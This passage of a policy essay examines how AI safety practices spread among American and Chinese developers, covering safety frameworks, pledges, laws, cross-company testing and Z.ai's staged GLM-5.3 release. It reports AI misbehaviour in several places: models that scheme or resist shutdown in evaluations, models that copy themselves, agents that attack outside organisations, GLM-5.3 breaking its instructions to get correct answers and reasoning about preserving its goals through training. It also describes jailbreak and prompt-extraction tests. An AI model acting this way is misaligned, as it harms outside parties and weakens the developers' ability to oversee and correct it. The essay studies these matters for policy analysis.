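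A smaller case more closely resembles Peltzman's drivers. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to its programming tool, Claude Code, to limit the files and internet connections the AI can reach. The company reported that, in its own use, the sandbox cut the tool's requests for permission by 84 percent. Engineers had traded some of the added safety for less supervision. This may still have been worthwhile, since people who receive constant requests tend to approve them without reading them.

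Both safeguards were Anthropic's own, so neither case shows what a company does with one it has learned from a competitor. They do suggest that a developer should find out how closely a rival supervises its AI agents before sharing a safeguard with it. Giving a rival a sandbox is unlikely to make it more reckless if its agents already work unsupervised, but staff who still check every step because they fear an accident might stop once they have a sandbox.

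## Safety policies and mutual testing among competing Western companies

An American developer can learn how a competitor supervises its AI agents much more easily if that competitor is in San Francisco than if it is in Beijing. Western developers hire from each other, their researchers go to the same conferences, and no government objects to their discussing safety. They still compete fiercely, but they face few political obstacles to engagement. If engagement can't make a rival safer under these conditions, it is unlikely to do so between the United States and China.

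### The first frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories. If tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic promised to pause until it had the protections required at the next level. Developers already ran such tests, but the policy was new in setting out beforehand what the company had to do after a bad result.

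OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act alone. OpenAI would release only models that rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection.

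By March 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Most of the policies included thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection against theft of the model, safeguards on its use and conditions for stopping. This strongly supports the premise that safety norms can transfer between companies, at least for written procedures, since a company needs no secrets or special equipment to write them.

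### Whether OpenAI and Google copied Anthropic

The order of publication and the policies' common design suggest imitation. Anthropic credited its policy with pushing OpenAI and Google DeepMind towards similar frameworks when it announced a 2026 revision, according to a summary by MarketNews. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and neither competitor has confirmed it in detail.

The wording of the frameworks doesn't establish whether the companies borrowed from one another. Each company uses its own terms, and nobody has found a copied mistake like the one in Venezuela's list of tax havens. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's security levels for protecting models against theft, but this shows only that both companies read the same report.

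They also had a common source for the central idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2023, and Anthropic has said that it wrote its policy in the spirit of a framework METR introduced. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government also asked six leading companies, including these three, to publish their safety policies.

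Staff movement is easier to document. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies shared many ideas about risk before either had a framework. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, who is responsible for its framework. That appointment can't explain what OpenAI did in 2023, but hires like it could pass on tacit knowledge about how to run a framework.

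Anthropic probably caused its competitors to publish sooner and in more detail. It is much less likely that they published only because of Anthropic, given what governments were asking for.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the sixteen companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those levels. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies, two of them Chinese, joined later.

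The deadline had a visible effect. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the summit opened, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the following days. They wanted to avoid being seen to break a promise, which is the social influence that Johnston found in Chinese arms control. If they had only been learning from Anthropic's experience, they would have had no reason to finish in the same fortnight. This influence did not work on the French developer Mistral, which signed at Seoul but was not among METR's twelve.

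xAI did the minimum at first. It published a draft that applied only to future models, promised a final version within three months and missed its own deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this in public, and one of them, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, called it "completely irresponsible". xAI published both a report on the model and a finished framework in August. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, the complaints are good evidence of a norm, since competitors thought a proper developer would have published. They may also have hurried xAI along, although the company had already said that a framework was coming.

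xAI's safety framework relies on two public tests, WMDP and MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety helped create. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI, so the framework's content more likely came through him than through any rival developer. xAI also set a low standard, since it would accept a model that lied under pressure in just under half of the MASK cases.

Even companies with established safety frameworks have published the accompanying reports late. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published any safety report, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring them. It had initially labelled the model experimental, which allowed it to dispute when the release had taken place.

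### When a competitor is less careful

A developer that follows a costly norm alone may lose business to one that doesn't, and most of the frameworks make some allowance for this. In the October 2024 version of its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. If it lowered them, it would have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

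Google DeepMind added in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly, and it promised to stay more protective than the competitor. Meta's clause is less obvious, but its most serious threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might fall outside it if a similar one were already available.

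These clauses appeared within about six months of one another, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's both require public disclosure. The companies may have imitated one another, but the similarities could also have arisen because all four faced the same competitors and their lawyers could see the same problem.

Anthropic went further in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company dropped its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. It also turned some demanding protections, including RAND's fourth security level, into recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind had described some of its own protections as industry recommendations a year earlier, so the weaker wording may have spread from Google to Anthropic.

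Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The rewritten policy argues that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. The employee who led the rewrite adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed for this, and that Anthropic was to blame for making people think its promise was unbreakable.

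In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else did so first. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may do little good if another has already released an equally dangerous model. But a second model can still do harm, because someone might steal it or it might fail in a different way. And if every company may relax its precautions when one competitor does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. Companies can publicly support a norm with this exception for years, then abandon it the first time it would require a sacrifice.

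The revision also added commitments. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to match a competitor's if they worked better and cost about the same. This promise works in the opposite direction from the escape clauses, because it lets a stricter practice spread. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, the power to request outside reviews of those reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months ahead of schedule. However, the goals are non-binding, and meeting one early is little evidence of what the company would do if meeting it delayed a product.

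Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still included the commitments about competitors, in an appendix. Frequent revision makes it hard to hold a developer to its word. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of protection to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released the first model that needed that level. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list that September. Some of these changes may be improvements, since early thresholds were guesses, but they also show that the companies are not simply converging on the strictest version.

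### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made the voluntary framework mandatory. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, a small sum for these companies, but a public finding against one would also embarrass it.

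The law lets each company choose its own thresholds. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyberattack abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that this model did not need the safeguards. Punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises, but also to write them vaguely.

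The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its regulators gained the power to fine companies a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for a safety framework much like existing ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

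Law can't explain why the first frameworks appeared, because all twelve that METR counted came before these duties applied, but it probably explains much of why companies keep them. A company that lost interest in the norm today would still need a framework to do business in California. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that ties its internal practices to Californian and European rules, according to FeedBagel's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to US government pre-release reviews*. Mistral's case also hints at law's influence, since the company signed a European code containing duties that it had been slow to meet under the Seoul pledge.

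The US government has encouraged testing without a law. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five major American developers now let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in 2024. If all five run similar tests, the reason may be that they share an examiner.

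The most important effect of the early frameworks may still be their spread into law. Legislators had working examples to copy, and Anthropic supported SB 53. Rivals don't need to persuade each other for a practice to spread this way. One developer shows that the practice is feasible, and a government then makes the developer's competitors adopt it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

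The companies' tests of each other's models are a better guide to practice than their safety frameworks, which are only documents. The tests ran in June and early July 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models had already been released. Each company used the same connection to the other's models that paying customers use, and each relaxed some external safeguards on its own models that would have blocked the tests.

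OpenAI (2025) describes four groups of tests. The first measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one trial, the instructions contained a secret password, and a user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it. Claude offered a poem about mushrooms instead. Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score on that set. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. On tests for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal of its own, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

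Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini broadly in line with its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused more concern because they sometimes gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorism. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) groups o4-mini with these two models.

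These results are useful, but they are not a ranking. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better than it knew Claude, and that some of its tests used attacks originally devised against OpenAI's models. Both companies also designed the situations to be difficult, so the failure rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter these failures.

In its list of lessons, OpenAI names no model change that it made because of Anthropic's findings. It says the findings mostly matched its existing research priorities and points to improvements in GPT-5. But most of the work on GPT-5 must have been finished when the tests ended, because the model came out about a month later, in early August. OpenAI had withdrawn an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in April, before the exercise began, so the exercise can't have caused its concern about flattery.

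The effect on testing was a little clearer. On one set of jailbreaks, Claude at first seemed weaker than o3, but the difference disappeared once OpenAI accounted for mistakes by the software that graded the answers. OpenAI said the exercise led it to re-examine some of its own tests, and that Anthropic's unfamiliar scenarios were valuable. Running a test on another developer's model can reveal a fault that doesn't show up on the models the test was built for. There is no good public evidence that either company has made a lasting change to its procedures.

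Anthropic soon cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Researchers at both companies still wanted to continue the joint tests. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped that such tests would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica.

### The agreement that failed

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a legally binding contract to test each other's models. The Information first reported the talks that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a summary in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have searched the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, for weaknesses and dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data.

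*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a report that the companies' plan reached the lawyers and then fell through "for unknown reasons". Ehsan offers three guesses as to why: a competitor might learn trade secrets, use the answers for distillation, or give warnings that create legal liability. Elon Musk also raised liability when he proposed a similar scheme, saying it would be "enormous" if a company ignored a rival's warning and released a model anyway.

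The first two explanations seem weaker, because any paying customer can already question a released model and the contract forbade each side from keeping the other's data. Liability is a better guess, though nobody involved has confirmed it. A competitor's written warning could be used as evidence against a company in court. Concern about liability would also explain why a law requiring such tests of everyone might succeed where a private contract failed.

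Other conduct in 2026 suggests that the companies do worry about disclosure. Both cited trade secrets in seeking control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). They cooperated more easily where their commercial interests matched. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

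Even a signed contract would have had a limited effect on releases. Tests of models already on sale can lead a company to fix or withdraw a product, but they come too late to inform the decision to launch it.

### Pauses in 2026

The best evidence of companies accepting setbacks for safety comes from the months after the July 2026 break-outs. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Anthropic did the same about two weeks later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic may have followed its competitor's example. But its own models had also attacked outside organisations, so each company seems to have had its own good reason to pause, like the friends in Shalizi and Thomas's story who both jump from a collapsing bridge.

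On 12 September Dario Amodei called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This contact clearly reached decision-makers, and the evidence of that is stronger here than in any US–China dialogue.

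Competition law is an obstacle, however, because companies that agree to slow down together may be restricting supply, whatever their motives. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on these grounds. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an exemption from antitrust law, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about certain dangers, which is much narrower than permission to slow down together.

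Anthropic then acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, though *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general releases. Anthropic also began a trial in which it will not use a new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In a footnote, he acknowledged that OpenAI had begun reviewing the risks of its internal training and use that summer. The footnote is evidence that Anthropic watches what its competitor does, but Amodei does not say that Anthropic copied the practice.

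Hours later OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. Critics suspected both companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. That suspicion is hard to dismiss, but Anthropic gives something up by delaying for six weeks, even if it also hopes to gain from regulation. The delay supports the premise of conduct for Anthropic more than the premise of cause, because the company had seen its own models misbehave and had strong reason to act without a rival's advice.

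### Capability cost and risk-taking

The frameworks and the 2025 tests probably did little to help rivals build more capable models. A framework sets out when a company will add safeguards or stop, and the tests covered only models that were already on sale.

The effect on risk-taking is harder to judge. Frontier safety frameworks let a developer release a more dangerous model once stronger safeguards are in place, so they have a form of risk compensation built in. Whether the safeguards outweigh the added danger depends on the thresholds, which each company still sets for itself.

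## What Chinese developers have promised and done

Western developers wrote their safety frameworks under pressure from competitors, governments and eventually the law. Chinese developers have faced less of that pressure, and most have had little contact with foreign safety researchers. Even so, many have signed safety pledges much like the Western ones. Very few have published tests for dangerous abilities, and only one, Z.ai, has openly held back a model's weights because of what people might do with them.

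### The pledge of December 2024

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached others. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a subsidiary of ByteDance, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the pledge.

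Under both pledges, companies promise to attack their own models to look for serious dangers (red-teaming), protect their systems, tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. The Chinese signatories also promise to set up safety and risk management teams, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Both pledges leave companies some discretion. For example, a Seoul signatory may keep information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

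The main difference is that the Chinese commitments lack Seoul's thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company can keep its promise without deciding what test result would stop a release. Singer suspects that such thresholds looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese commitments are stricter in other areas, including data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models.

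Singer sees the two pledges as a "surprising consensus" between developers in rival countries. Some passages use identical language, and he concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese version. That is strong evidence of influence on the document, but the Chinese developers could have copied the public text without a meeting. Singer also hoped that many more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025, but that did not happen.

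The domestic pledge could still matter more than its wording suggests. The same alliance organised a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that, according to Singer, laid the foundations for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

#### The 2025 version

In July 2025 the alliance's parent think tank and several partners, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The revision added promises to cooperate internationally and to guard against frontier risks, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site. The new clauses bring the text closer to the Seoul commitments, but they do not specify when a company must stop developing or deploying a model.

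DeepSeek and some other important companies were missing from this second round, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out. Their absence may mean little, because the revised text may have been a plan for further work rather than a new pledge for companies to sign. That same month, DeepSeek and other signatories described how they had carried out the original commitments. These descriptions cannot have been very informative, because *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, May 2026) and an earlier article on Chinese companies complained that the signatories had still not publicly detailed how they were meeting the commitments.

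### Two meanings of safety

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, makes the main objection to Singer's reading: companies can sign similar promises and mean quite different things by them. The objection is based on the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and which officials have often used for social stability.

He points to standards that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December pledge had helped write the standards, so they may have had this sort of test in mind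 when they promised red-teaming.

Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's cultural policies instead. Alibaba's Qwen named some but also promoted official initiatives. The answers are consistent with the standards, but the test was small, with only three models and one question.

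Singer is right about where the text came from, but as Colville rightly argues, similar wording is weak evidence of what companies test for. A company that runs the political tests every month already has the staff and software to test whether its models would help with biological weapons. But it has no legal reason to do so, and its engineers may consider safety work finished once the censors are satisfied.

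#### What Chinese law requires

China requires companies to register generative AI services offered to its public, under rules that took effect in August 2023 and mostly concern content. According to Inferential Gap, as of May 2026 the rules did not require frontier safety frameworks or tests for dangerous abilities. They also did not cover models used only internally or weights uploaded to foreign platforms such as Hugging Face. A developer could therefore release a model's weights worldwide without the approval it might need to launch a chatbot in China using the same model.

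Chinese officials have begun to address a broader range of AI risks. In September 2024 a committee under the Cyberspace Administration issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that covers misuse and loss of control as well as content. A second version followed a year later (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025)) and a third in September 2026. According to headlines in *AI Safety in China* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the regulator has also drawn attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology.

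Binding rules may follow. On 29 June 2026, China's cabinet called for better testing and certification systems. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) describes this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to control model releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* predicts stricter treatment for riskier open models rather than a ban.

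Political control has not become less important as these other concerns have grown. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) finds that political requirements are increasingly part of Chinese AI standards. Contacts close to the regulators likewise described safety mainly as information control to Alvin Graylin, an Asia Society fellow who attended the 2026 World AI Conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

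### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025 Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed lab that trains its own models, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It is the closest Chinese counterpart to a Western frontier safety framework, and describes how a developer should identify severe risks, test for them, reduce them and decide whether to go ahead.

The framework sets red lines, which mark risks that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching a red one. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can release them with routine monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and limits on who can use them. Developers should suspend development or release of models in the red zone. Testers place a model in a zone by considering what it can do, who might misuse it and where people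 will use it. An ability that is acceptable in a sealed laboratory might therefore be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download for free.

The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers: hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and a few reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. The testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

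Foreign influence on this work is easy to see. The thresholds resemble those in the American frameworks, and the phrase "red lines" recalls the scientists' statement from Beijing. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect is free to download, so its use shows that a foreign practice can spread to China, but not that a meeting was necessary.

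The laboratory published a second test report in February 2026, which used harder hacking scenarios and examined whether AI agents become less safe as they learn from experience. At the Shanghai conference that July, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan to test models and agents throughout their development. Paul Triolo, who attended, thinks the laboratory may be China's most capable tester of frontier models. But he found little evidence that it can demand to see a company's model before release, or that a bad test result would affect a regulator's decision.

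### What the companies publish

Chinese companies have been much less open about dangerous abilities than the laboratory has. For its May 2026 article, Inferential Gap checked recent launch posts and technical reports from developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Z.ai. None gave results from safety tests. DeepSeek had published some for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights.

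Companies may run tests without publishing the results. Independent ratings mostly measure what companies disclose, so they cannot show whether this happens. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades of D or D−, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ or C. Meta and xAI did about as badly as the Chinese companies, which suggests that nationality is only part of the explanation.

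Tests of the models are better evidence. The American government's test of DeepSeek's R1 found weaknesses, as did later outside tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave riskier answers than leading American models to questions whose answers could be put to dangerous use. Testers could also remove Kimi's safeguards cheaply with further training.

Chinese testers have reported problems too. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves and told them to do it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, also found high risks in Chinese models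 but mostly didn't name the developers (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Anonymous results help engineers who read them but put little public pressure on any one company.

Concordia AI provides the best ongoing comparison. It published a new edition of its survey of Chinese AI safety in July 2026, and its platform tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere (*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk scores had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed an important threshold. These trends cover the whole group, so they do not show that Chinese developers did worse than American ones.

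#### The Seoul pledge by the same measure

AI Frontiers concluded in late 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Z.ai advertised its signature to investors, but according to Inferential Gap, an independent tracker found that by the February 2025 deadline the company had given no evidence of progress in any of the pledge's five areas. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of a full framework from Z.ai, MiniMax or 01.AI.

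By METR's count, twelve of the seventeen signatories from outside China had published a safety framework by March 2025. IBM, Samsung and Mistral were among those that had not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still counted at least twelve companies with frameworks that November. Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the pledge, however. Google was late with a safety report, xAI missed its own deadline, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. Western companies have still done clearly better than Chinese ones on documents and disclosure. It is less certain that they are better at keeping promises that conflict with a launch, because few Chinese companies have published promises precise enough to tell whether they kept them.

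### The release of GLM-5.3

The most informative Chinese case in the summer of 2026 was Z.ai. On 11 July its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company planned to commit about ten billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to interpretability research. The letter followed a volatile week for Z.ai's shares and came while the company was raising about $4 billion, so it also had to reassure investors. Z.ai's spending and hiring on interpretability will show whether Tang's pledge was sincere.

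On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said it would use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, and would give selected security partners early access in controlled settings (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons.

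Z.ai was also frank about the danger, reporting that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reproduces these figures. Japan's AI safety institute later tested the published model and also found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)).

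Z.ai gave up very little by delaying. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, so the company kept earning money while it held back the free version. Moonshot had waited 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, apparently for technical reasons, so Z.ai's pause was only three days longer than a competitor's ordinary one. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it knew its test results. Inferential Gap would have preferred an open-ended delay that depended on those results.

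Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is a competitor, and the comparison favours closed models because Anthropic can filter every conversation with Claude, while Z.ai has no control over downloaded copies. But Z.ai had acknowledged that loss of control before it published the weights.

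Z.ai therefore followed a safety norm in practice by testing for a danger, disclosing it and delaying release. But it did not follow the norm when it decided to publish, where following it would have required a large sacrifice. Open release also had benefits. Hugging Face used the previous GLM model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models in July, after American models had refused to help.

#### Testing without an invitation

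People outside China could learn most of this without Z.ai's cooperation. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose highly capable models are open to the same scrutiny. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke its instructions to reach a correct answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

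Like the monitoring of CFC-11, this kind of testing can embarrass those responsible. It also gives Z.ai's engineers free information about their model's faults. But the results came after anyone could download GLM-5.3, too late for Z.ai to withdraw it. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company keeps private.

### Contact and conduct compared

If engagement works, developers with more foreign contact should behave better. The table shows the public record. A dash means there is no clear public evidence, which doesn't prove that nothing happened.

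| Developer | Contact with foreign safety researchers | Pledges | Published framework | Danger tests published before release | Release delayed or restricted for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2024 | Seoul; December 2024 | — | Hacking scores, two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights | Weights delayed two weeks |
| DeepSeek | — | December 2024 | — | — | — |
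| Alibaba | Bletchley summit, 2023 | December 2024 | — | — | — |
| Tencent | Bletchley summit, 2023 | December 2024 | — | — | — |
| ByteDance | Interview with the American AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024 | December 2024, through a subsidiary | — | — | — |
| Moonshot | — | — | — | — | Curbs on using Kimi for cyberattacks, October 2026 |
| MiniMax | — | Seoul, joined later | — | — | — |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shared a Shanghai safety forum with Yoshua Bengio, 2026 | Helped publish the 2025 text | July 2025 | Compares many developers' models | — |

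Z.ai and Shanghai AI Laboratory have the most contact and the best records, as supporters of engagement would predict. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the red lines in Beijing, and Tang signed the statement from Venice. Ideas from American laboratories clearly reached Tang, whose letter uses the terms "mechanistic interpretability", a field that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah pioneered, and "superalignment", which OpenAI popularised.

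Two organisations are too few to show a pattern, though, and both may have sought contact because they already cared about safety. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, where many of China's safety-minded scientists work. Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit and signed the domestic pledge, but neither step has visibly changed what they publish.

The timing also casts some doubt on the claim that contact improved Z.ai's conduct. Its leaders attended the dialogues in 2024, and the company then missed the Seoul deadline. In 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it and makes foreign organisations nervous about working with it. Its conduct improved in 2026, after contact had become harder. The earlier meetings may have had a delayed effect, or something else in 2026 may have caused the improvement.

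Most meetings may be too short to change anyone's mind. The newsletter Inferential Gap has found that Chinese engineers often dismiss catastrophic risk, or expect the government to step in, but that these answers seem instinctive rather than considered. Its sample is small, by its own account. Patient discussion might persuade some of these engineers, but Track 2 meetings are brief, and participants feel some pressure to agree with their own side.

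### Other explanations

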